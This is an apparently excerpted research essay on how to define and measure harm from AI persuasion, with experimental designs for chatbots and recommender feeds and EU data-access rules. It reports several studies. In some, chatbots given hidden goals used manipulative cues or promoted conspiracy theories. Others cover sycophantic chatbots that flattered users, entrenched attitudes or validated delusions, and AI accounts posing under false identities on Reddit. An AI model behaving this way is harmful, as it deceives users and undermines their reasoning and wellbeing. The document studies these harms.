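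That verdict seems wrong to anyone who objects to the lying itself. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this kind of wrong *process harm*. Manipulation causes it by undermining people's ability to reason, whether or not the manipulation works. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the manipulation changes what people believe or do, to their detriment. Simon similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

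Akbulut and colleagues measured both manipulative cues and changes in belief in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, while others read one-sided information cards. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, when its instructions called for such cues, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. Counting manipulative replies is therefore a poor way to estimate belief change, and measuring belief change alone would have missed that one version used manipulative cues much more often.

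This standard is hard to apply because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of manipulation. If manipulation means bypassing reason altogether, guilt trips and peer pressure don't qualify because the target still deliberates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out. A looser definition covers too much. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) notes that people often accept testimony at face value because they trust the source, and a doctor isn't manipulating patients just because they take the doctor's word for something.

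Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, which would make the lack of disclosure what is wrong with undisclosed steering. Disclosure is easier to check, since an auditor can read a system prompt. But nagging is manipulative even though it is obvious, and much hidden influence is harmless. For example, a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, which affects what customers choose, but few of them would want an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the existence of unavoidable influence doesn't excuse deliberate influence. It gives the example of a packed train, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to shove a rival out of the door. This argument works against a company that tells its chatbot to favour a candidate, but is less effective against a ranker trained only to predict clicks, because the operator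 may not know that it skews the feed.

Damage to the person is closest to what people ordinarily mean by harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, so they use small stand-ins for it. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to give up part of a bonus to invest in a fictitious fund or try a fictitious food supplement.

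Asking users whether they are satisfied is not an adequate test of harm. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports experiments with 2,405 people in which a single exchange with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to make up after a quarrel, yet they trusted and preferred such chatbots.

The strongest objection is that someone has to decide what is good for a person. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, leave this to the person's own values. They count a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less authentically their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Researchers then have to know what those values were before the chatbot could change them.

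Some harm may not be visible in any one person's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that manipulative content could erode public trust in information systems. To study collective harm, researchers need to know both what people believe and what they share, which can differ.

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rate how likely they would be to share it. Debunking cut the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion raised it by less than 9 points with Claude and Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. People who had come to believe a theory were apparently still reluctant to endorse it in public, although they might act differently when posting for real.

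The collective standard can disguise a political preference. If a feed moves voters to the right, conservatives may think voters have become better informed, while liberals may think democracy has been damaged. Researchers can partly avoid this by choosing outcomes that both sides accept in advance, such as whether voters know the candidates' positions.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a chatbot tells Ian that ten people developed a heart condition after being vaccinated, but leaves out that four million people had the vaccine. Every sentence would pass a fact-check, but Ian would still get a false idea of the risk. Something like this happened in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. When GPT-4o had to argue accurately for a conspiracy theory, only 5.9% of its supporting claims were clearly false, but belief in the theory still rose.

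Ian may have reasoned well. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) distinguishes telling people falsehoods from showing them a biased selection of data, and shows mathematically how a rational person responds to examples chosen to fit their own hypothesis. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even a perfect reasoner can become certain of something false if a chatbot keeps agreeing with them. A definition of manipulation that requires faulty reasoning would therefore miss this case.

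The accuracy standard covers this case if the study records Ian's belief about the risk as well as checking the chatbot's sentences. It also matters whether Ian was told that he was hearing only one side. A barrister also presents one side, but the jury knows this and hears from the other barrister.

In the second case, a company secretly instructs its chatbot to talk users out of a false belief about vaccines. The users benefit by the accuracy standard, and their health may benefit too. But the company has steered them without telling them, and if its chatbot invents evidence, the company has also manipulated them. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, 11.8% of the debunking chatbot's supporting claims were false, so some people may have reached a more accurate belief for bad reasons.

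The good result doesn't settle the matter, because the company could use the same kind of hidden instruction to spread a falsehood. Users might not notice, since participants found the promoting and debunking chatbots about equally unbiased. Secrecy may also be unnecessary. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* summarises an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which debunking worked whether they thought they were talking with a human or an AI. The experiment didn't test what happens when people learn about the instruction, and a company would need that comparison before claiming that it had to hide one.

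The third case is a feed that makes people care more about crime and less about health care, without changing any factual belief. X's ranked feed shifted people's priorities in a similar way, but Gauthier and colleagues found that other attitudes changed too, so it isn't a pure example of this case.

Accuracy isn't relevant in this case, because "crime matters more than health care" isn't a factual claim. The shift also need not hurt anyone personally. The collective standard fits best, because voters' priorities affect what governments do. But every newspaper editor changes readers' priorities by choosing a front page, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, so a researcher who calls the shift harmful has to either say which priorities people should have had or object to how the shift came about. To support an objection to how it came about, the study would have to record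 whether users knew what the feed was promoting and whether they still endorsed their new priorities after finding out.

### How an average can hide harm

Even with an agreed standard, the average effect can be misleading. If a chatbot makes half its users 10 points more distrustful of a vaccine and the other half 10 points less, the average doesn't change.

Chatbots that agree with their users could produce this pattern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, in which brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts. Such chatbots would move people on opposite sides in opposite directions.

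Researchers can detect whether a chatbot polarizes people by measuring the gap between those who started out on opposite sides. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did this with 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting a stock market. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. A version instructed to be more sycophantic still narrowed the gap, but by less.

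The two studies may differ because one covered polarized political topics and the other mostly economic choices. Whether a narrower gap is good can depend on the task. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 SD, but where people have different tastes, becoming more alike could mean that some moved away from what they wanted.

The gap still doesn't show how many people a system harmed. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even a randomized experiment generally can't identify that number, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the treatment. It can only set limits. If a share *p*₀ of people would hold an accurate belief without the chatbot and *p*₁ with it, then

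max(0, *p*₀ − *p*₁) ≤ share who lose an accurate belief ≤ min(*p*₀, 1 − *p*₁).

The upper limit holds because anyone who loses an accurate belief must be among those who are right without the chatbot and among those who are wrong with it. If 60% of people are right in each arm of an experiment, the average effect is zero, but the share harmed could be anything from 0% to 40%.

Recording more about people beforehand narrows the range of estimates for how many lost an accurate belief. Suppose the chatbot raises accuracy from 90% to 98% among the half of participants who trust doctors, and lowers it from 30% to 22% among the rest. Then between 0% and 2% of the first group and between 8% and 30% of the second lost an accurate belief, which is between 4% and 16% of all participants.

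Even when average effects match, the share of people whose beliefs change a lot can also differ. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, promoting and debunking the theory had average effects of about the same size, but belief moved by at least 40 points in 7% of people whose chatbot promoted it and 16% of those whose chatbot debunked it.

If the average change in belief shrinks from 12 points to 2 after six months, everyone may have kept a 2-point change, or one person in six may have kept the full 12. The second is more worrying if those people also stop taking their medicine, which a survey of beliefs wouldn't reveal.

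### Rare and severe cases

The worst harms may affect very few people. If a chatbot moves one user in 10,000 by 80 points toward a dangerous delusion and affects nobody else, the average moves by 0.008 points. An experiment with 4,000 users would have about a two-thirds chance of including no such person.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users, these false positives would be enough to produce the whole psychosis estimate.

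These figures also don't show what ChatGPT caused, since people who already have psychosis use chatbots. An experiment to test whether some feature doubled the weekly rate from 0.07% to 0.14% would need roughly 34,000 people in each group.

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for risky ones. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed an elaborate story of persecution. They mostly measured potential because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. In a few transcripts, some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and others regretted sending messages it had written for them. In a separate set of rated conversations, users approved of those with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than usual, so a company that relied on ratings could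 miss the problem or make it worse.

Case reports provide more detail about the people affected. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examined 185 accounts from people who believed that chatbots had harmed someone's mental health, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the conversations of people who had experienced delusions. Such records can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion and can reveal which warning signs came first. But the 185 accounts were self-selected, and the study makes no claim about how common such harm is or whether chatbots cause it. For example, someone may talk to a chatbot all night because they are entering a manic episode.

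## Designs for measuring belief change across a population

For a regulator considering a ranking rule, or a company considering a change to its chatbot, the estimand is the total effect on a whole population's average belief over a stated period. This *population effect* compares one system with a named alternative:

population effect = average of Y(everyone has system A) − average of Y(everyone has system B).

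The outcome Y might be each adult's distrust of a vaccine after a year. The average includes adults who never open the app, because users can influence them through conversation. Suppose 60% of adults use a platform and a new ranking shifts their beliefs by 0.05 SD, while conversation shifts the beliefs of the other 40% by 0.01 SD. The population effect is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.034 SD.

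Nobody can observe the same society under both systems, so every design relies on an assumption for part of the comparison. Besides the average belief, researchers should choose a second measure in advance, such as the gap between people who started on opposite sides, because shifts in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged.

### Six designs compared

| Design | Estimand | Main assumption | Spillovers captured | Duration | Who could run it |
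|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run holdout: a few users keep the old system | Effect of a person's own system when nearly everyone else has the new one | Contacts and authors would behave the same if everyone had the old system | Almost none | Years | The platform |
| Rollout randomized by region | Effect of giving the system to nearly everyone in a region | Few influential ties cross regional borders | Most of those between residents | Months to a year or two | The platform, perhaps at a regulator's request |
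| Randomized default ranking or system prompt | Effect of the default, including on people who change it | People's assignments don't affect one another | Almost none if assigned by person | Weeks to years | The platform, or researchers with their own software |
| Encouragement to use or stop using | Effect on people who respond to the encouragement | The encouragement changes beliefs only through use | Few | Weeks to months | Independent researchers |
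| New-user cohorts randomized at sign-up | Effect of someone's first months or years with the system | New users resemble the people the study is meant to describe | Few | Years | The platform |
| Audit combined with a measured dose effect | Predicted effect of the extra content | Each extra post has the same effect in ordinary use as in the experiment | Only those in the dose experiment | As long as the dose experiment | Independent researchers |

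Randomizing by region comes closest to measuring the population effect. A holdout is much easier to keep going for years, but it misses nearly all of the indirect effect because the held-out users live among people who have the new system. An old ranker that nobody maintains also gets worse with time, so a five-year holdout may measure the effect of poor maintenance rather than the effect of the new system.

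Researchers can randomize the default feed to answer a narrower question that legislators often ask, which is how changing the default would affect people's beliefs. If the law required feeds to open in chronological order, some people would switch straight back to the algorithmic feed. The estimate should include their beliefs, because the law would still allow people to switch.

In the experiments on Facebook and X, the ranked feed could already have influenced whom participants followed. Studying cohorts of new users avoids this limitation because they haven't followed anyone yet. But people who join an established platform in 2027 probably differ from those who joined ten years earlier, and the posts they see come from people who have spent years learning what the ranked feed promotes.

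The last design multiplies two existing results. The earlier estimate that X's extra polarizing posts make people about one degree colder toward the other party combined an audit with a re-ranking experiment in this way. The experiment's confidence interval alone gives a range of about 0.1 to 1.9 degrees, and doubts about the audit or the assumption that the effect is proportional to exposure add further uncertainty. The method is useful for deciding whether a larger study would be worth its cost.

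### How many people a study needs

The eight-week chatbot experiment estimated an effect of 0.034 SD, and the six-month re-ranking experiment found effects of similar size. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 51st, so a study testing for such effects needs enough statistical power to detect very small changes.

Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as they suppose. With two equal groups, a two-sided test and the usual 5% threshold,

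people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)².

For 0.034 SD this gives about 13,600 people per group. Halving the effect to be detected would quadruple the number.

Earlier surveys of the same people can reduce it a great deal. Most of the variation in a survey about vaccines exists before the study starts, because people already disagree. A researcher who knows what Ian thought last month has to account only for how far he has moved since. If earlier answers predict a share R² of the variation in the final ones, the study needs only 1 − R² times as many people. When any two surveys of the same person have correlation *r*, *k* earlier surveys give

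R² = kr² ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r].

| Earlier surveys of the same belief | People per group if r = 0.7 | People per group if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,600 | 13,600 |
| One | 6,900 | 4,900 |
| Three | 5,300 | 3,600 |
| Six | 4,700 | 3,200 |

The first earlier survey saves the most. Later ones help by averaging out careless answers and passing moods.

Velez and colleagues adjusted for six earlier measures of attitudes to universal basic income. With 2,566 respondents, their standard error was 0.018 SD; without adjustment, it would have been about 0.040 SD. The reduction is equivalent to removing roughly 80% of the variance, though some of it came from other recorded traits and from how they scored the outcome. With the same precision per respondent, a study could detect an effect of 0.034 SD with about 2,800 people per group. Their own experiment was smaller, and an ordinary two-sided test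 would have had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of the size they found.

The earlier surveys have to come before assignment, or adjusting for them could remove part of the effect. They are less useful for a new rumour, since few people have a settled opinion about it. Someone who answers six surveys about vaccines may guess what the study is about, so researchers should mix the important questions with others.

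Encouragement designs need far more people. If a payment changes whether 20% of people use a chatbot, an effect of 0.034 SD on those people averages 0.0068 SD across everyone offered the payment. Detecting that average effect without covariates would take about 340,000 people per group, 25 times as many as detecting an average effect of 0.034 SD.

### Sample sizes when regions are assigned

How much precision a study loses by assigning whole regions depends on the *intra-region correlation*, the share of the variation in beliefs that lies between regions. With *m* people surveyed per region and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

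1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 500 people per region and a within-region correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 6. A survey of 100,000 people in 200 regions is then as informative as one of about 16,700 unrelated people, and the smallest effect it can detect with 80% power is about 0.043 standard deviations.

| Regions | People surveyed in each | Total surveyed | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
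| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | 0.043 SD |
| 200 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.040 SD |
| 400 | 250 | 100,000 | 0.033 SD |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.025 SD |

Surveying ten times as many people in the same 200 regions hardly improves precision. Spreading the same 100,000 people over more regions improves it considerably, but the regions are then smaller and capture less of the indirect effect.

Earlier surveys help much only if they predict how whole regions will differ. If they explained 80% of the differences among neighbours but none of the differences between regions, the 0.043 would fall only to 0.040, compared with 0.019 if they explained 80% of both. Regional averages are probably stable from one month to the next, but a factory closure or a local scandal can shift one during the study in a way no earlier survey would predict.

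### A design for a recommender

The study would ask whether a platform's engagement-based ranking changes what a country's adults believe, compared with a chronological default.

**Assignment.** The platform and the researchers divide the country into 400 regions that contain most of their residents' close friendships. They pair regions with similar past survey and election results, then flip a coin to decide which region in each pair gets an app that opens on a chronological feed of followed accounts and which gets one that opens on the ranked feed. Everyone can change the setting. A random tenth of users in each region get the opposite default. Comparing people who have the same default but live in regions assigned different defaults shows the effect of other residents' feeds.

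The study compares the ranking, as the company maintains it that year, with a new chronological default. Existing users keep the accounts that past recommendations led them to follow, so the study measures the effect of changing the default, not the effect of the algorithm's whole history. The researchers analyse people who join during the year separately because they have no such history.

**Outcomes.** A survey organization independent of the platform recruits 250 adults per region by post, including people who don't use the platform. It surveys them three times before the change and again three, six and twelve months after it. The main outcome is how accurately people judge a list of true and false claims that reviewers from different political parties have agreed on in advance. Secondary outcomes are policy priorities, hostility toward the other side and guesses about what other people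 believe. At the $10 per survey that Velez and colleagues paid for their final one, surveying 100,000 people once would cost $1 million, excluding staff and recruitment.

After a year, every region gets the same default, and the organization surveys everyone again six months later. If the regions still differ, that would be evidence that the effects last.

**Evidence against an effect.** Before the study starts, the researchers state the smallest effect they care about. A reasonable choice might be 0.05 SD, which would move about two people in a hundred across the midpoint of opinion. Even without data from earlier surveys, an estimate near zero would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.023 to 0.023 SD, which would be evidence against a one-year effect as large as 0.05 SD. Many readers would also call an interval from −0.02 to 0.09 SD a null result, but it would be inconclusive because it includes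 both zero and 0.05 SD.

The meaning of a null result also depends on which feed people used. If most people in the chronological regions switched back to the ranked feed within a week, a null result would count against the usefulness of a default rule but would be little evidence about the effects of ranking. No result from this design could rule out an effect on what authors with a national audience write.

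### A design for a chatbot

Velez and colleagues open with an episode from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. People noticed quickly, but a slight lean in ordinary answers could last much longer, possibly without the company knowing. This design tests whether a popular chatbot's answers on contested subjects move its users toward the positions it tends to favour.

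In a preliminary audit, the researchers pick ten subjects that users often raise and put a sample of consenting users' real questions to two versions of the chatbot. One is the ordinary version, and the other is the same model with an added instruction to give the evidence and the best case for each side on any of the ten subjects. For each subject, the researchers record which side the ordinary version favours compared with the instructed one. If the two versions give much the same answers, there is no reason to run the experiment.

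Velez and colleagues' preparations show why replaying real questions is worthwhile. With their first draft of the covert instruction, the chatbot raised universal basic income in 8 of 40 conversations (20%) when arguing for it, but in only 2 of 40 (5%) when arguing against it. After they revised the wording, the rates were closer, at 30% and 23%. In the first week of live use, the chatbot still raised it with 29% of participants when arguing for it and 16% when arguing against it, so the audit has to continue during the experiment.

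About 8,000 existing users agree to take part and answer six surveys before anything changes. The company then randomly assigns half of them to each version for a year, with everyone in a household getting the same one. If 70% of participants answer the final survey, about 2,800 remain in each group. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.034 standard deviations between the groups, provided the earlier surveys improve precision as much as they did in the eight-week experiment.

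**Outcomes.** The main outcome is how far participants' beliefs move toward the side the ordinary version favoured in the audit, averaged over the ten topics. This scoring keeps leans in different political directions from cancelling out. The researchers report accuracy separately for topics with a known answer.

Before assignment, each participant names someone they often talk to, and the researchers invite that person to answer the same surveys. Any difference between the two groups of friends would be an indirect effect of the chatbot. With 2,800 friends per group, the study could reliably detect this effect only if it were at least about 0.034 SD, so a null result would be weak evidence that the chatbot has no indirect effect.

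The surveys continue through the year. Three months after everyone has returned to the same version, a final survey tests whether any difference between the groups remains.

**Evidence against an effect.** If the entire 95% interval were below 0.05 SD, and the audit confirmed that the versions had kept giving different answers, the result would count against a practically important effect of the chatbot's lean. If participants rarely discussed the ten subjects, the result would still count against such an effect on the average user with current habits, but it wouldn't show what would happen if people started asking chatbots about politics every day.

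### Attrition, switching and updates

Small differences in who drops out can distort estimates of small effects. In the X experiment, 22.7% of people assigned to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those assigned to keep their feed. If the additional dropouts had differed from everyone else by one standard deviation, they would have biased the comparison by about 0.023 SD. That is small compared with the 0.12 SD effect of switching the algorithm on, but it is two thirds the size of a 0.034 SD effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that selective dropout did not drive their results.

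Dropout was nearly equal across groups in the eight-week chatbot experiment, with 81.2% or 81.3% of each group answering the final survey. Keeping it equal is harder over a year, because people who dislike their assigned version have longer to leave. Both designs therefore have to keep people in the study after they leave the service. In the recommender design, an independent organization contacts people by post, so someone who deletes the app can still answer. In the chatbot design, the researchers have to keep paying people for surveys after they cancel their accounts.

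An experiment on one platform can correctly measure the effect of a regulator changing that platform's default, because any movement to rival apps, like that in the Facebook experiment, is part of the effect. It gives the wrong answer if the regulator plans to change every platform's default, because people will then have no similar service to switch to. Testing the broader rule would require several rival companies to change their defaults in the same regions at the same time, which they would be unlikely to do unless a law made them.

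Many people use more than one chatbot. If participants hold half of their conversations about the ten subjects with another company's chatbot, the measured difference will be roughly half what it would be if they used only one. The researchers can ask participants to share their histories from other services, which would show how much the treatment was diluted. They shouldn't drop the people who used a second chatbot, because the version someone was assigned may have led them to use it.

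Companies also update their models every few months, and no company would freeze a popular product for a year. In the chatbot design, the company can apply each update to both groups on the same day and leave the additional instruction in place. The comparison then stays fair, and the estimate describes the instruction's average effect across that year's models. The researchers rerun the audit after each update, because a new model might ignore the instruction or already give balanced answers without it, and the two groups would then be using effectively the same chatbot.

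In a study of a recommender, some changes can affect only the ranked feed. The company has to record and date each of these changes, including emergency measures like those Facebook took in 2020, and tell the researchers about them. Automated accounts in both kinds of region can check that the record is complete. If the company makes its ranked feed less inflammatory six months into the study, the researchers should still report the planned result for the year, along with separate estimates for before and after the change.

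Changing things in both groups can also cause problems. After Velez and colleagues added economic topics for everyone midway through their experiment, the comparison was still fair, but it no longer described people who were deciding entirely for themselves how to use a chatbot.

### Working with a platform or without one

Only a platform can randomize regions, assign a feed at sign-up or keep a holdout for years. Independent researchers have to use the settings a platform offers, such as X's choice of two feeds. For the X experiment, YouGov contacted 13,265 people. Of these, 4,965 finished, and only 599 of those who finished ran the browser extension at the end.

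Researchers who build their own service don't depend on a company, and they control every instruction and have a record of every conversation. But they have to persuade people to use it. Of those who joined Velez and colleagues' platform, 51.5% were registered Democrats and 16.4% Republicans, compared with 39.3% and 31.3% of all registered voters in the three states. They also voted more often. Researchers can reweight for party and turnout, but people willing to switch to an unfamiliar chatbot for three months may also differ in ways that voter files don't record.

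Partnering with the company that runs the feed gives researchers more resources, but it also gives the company more ways to influence the result. The most useful safeguard would be to divide the work. Outside researchers would draw the random assignments and publish their analysis plan before the study starts. A separate organization would hold the survey answers so that the company couldn't see how beliefs were changing while it still controlled the feed. The contract should also let the researchers publish whatever they find.

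### Access to platform data in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a way to obtain data that a company would rather not share. Its strictest duties apply to services that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These services must assess risks to civic discourse, elections and public health, provide researchers with data, and offer at least one recommender option that isn't based on profiling (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

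The European Commission added ChatGPT to the list in August 2026. It was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and the Commission classified it as a search engine (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*), so in late 2026 nobody can yet say how a request for data about its conversations would fare.

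Article 40(4) of the Act covers data that the public can't see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers may ask for, and several would be valuable for the designs above:

- records of what content individual users saw and how they responded to it
- the data that a platform uses to personalize recommendations
- the results of A/B tests of new features
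- changelogs, which would help researchers identify updates made during a study.

The right covers only data that companies hold, so a company can answer that the data doesn't exist. Platforms rarely record what their users believe about vaccines, and Article 40 doesn't oblige them to run experiments. The most promising use of the right may be to add surveys to experiments that companies run anyway. Researchers could recruit consenting users, survey them over a year, and ask the platform what each of them saw and which version each was assigned. The regulation anticipates that researchers will combine platform data with data from other sources. However, it mentions the "results" of A/B tests, and if regulators take that to mean only summary figures, researchers couldn't link each user's assignment to their survey answers.

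Researchers apply to the national regulator of the country where the company is based, which is Ireland for most large platforms. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a formal request. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data, describe how they will protect it and promise to publish their results free of charge.

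Few applicants have found this easy. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their application for data to study paid political content on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and were rejected on 19 February 2026 for failing five of seven criteria. They hadn't adequately justified the data and time frames or shown that they could keep the data secure. They also hadn't proved that they were eligible researchers, because their documents weren't in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied through the Dutch regulator, whose opinion turned out not to bind the Irish one. They advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and data protection officers from the start.

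Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). No researcher had obtained access at that point (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). On 16 September, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications (Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026). She added that each platform requires a separate application, which makes it harder to follow people who move between services. Research teams planning a study for 2027 would be unwise to depend on Article 40 alone.

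European rules also affect the experiments themselves. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board adopted in September, says that platforms should present their ranking options equally and shouldn't nudge users toward one based on profiling. An experiment that moves people to a chronological default probably fits this advice better than one that moves them to a ranked feed. The guidelines also say that a platform should stop collecting and processing data to profile users while they have the non-profiling option selected. The platform then couldn't calculate what its ranker would have shown those users, so researchers would need volunteers or automated accounts to compare the feeds.

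### Consent

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. Some accounts took on false identities, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members didn't know they were in an experiment until the moderators announced it in April 2025. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish the results.

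The researchers had argued that only a secret experiment could measure how persuasive AI is in real life, because people would respond differently if they knew about it. They had a point, since a warning can make people suspicious. But the members had agreed to argue with other people, not to take part in research or confide in a machine with an invented trauma. The researchers also lost the evidence they had wanted to protect, because they had kept the experiment secret.

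The eight-week chatbot experiment shows that researchers can obtain consent while withholding some details of a study. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information, but not which subject the chatbot would raise or which side it would take. They could decline before the experiment began. The researchers also set up automatic alerts for conversations that looked unsafe, so that someone could step in.

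A general warning of this kind may still reduce the effect. Researchers could randomly give some participants a vague warning and others a specific one to see whether the effect shrinks as the warning becomes more explicit. If both groups responded to the chatbot in the same way, the case for secrecy would be much weaker. The test couldn't include people who received no warning.

Consent is hardest to obtain in the regional design, because researchers can't ask millions of users individually, and excluding those who don't reply would leave too few treated people to influence one another. Survey participants can consent in the usual way. For everyone else, the platform would change a default setting, which it could lawfully do without a study. The researchers could limit the experiment to feeds that the company would be willing to offer everyone, announce it publicly, have an outside ethics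 committee review it, and let users switch back with one tap. Users who switch back would weaken the contrast between regions, so the researchers would have to survey more regions.
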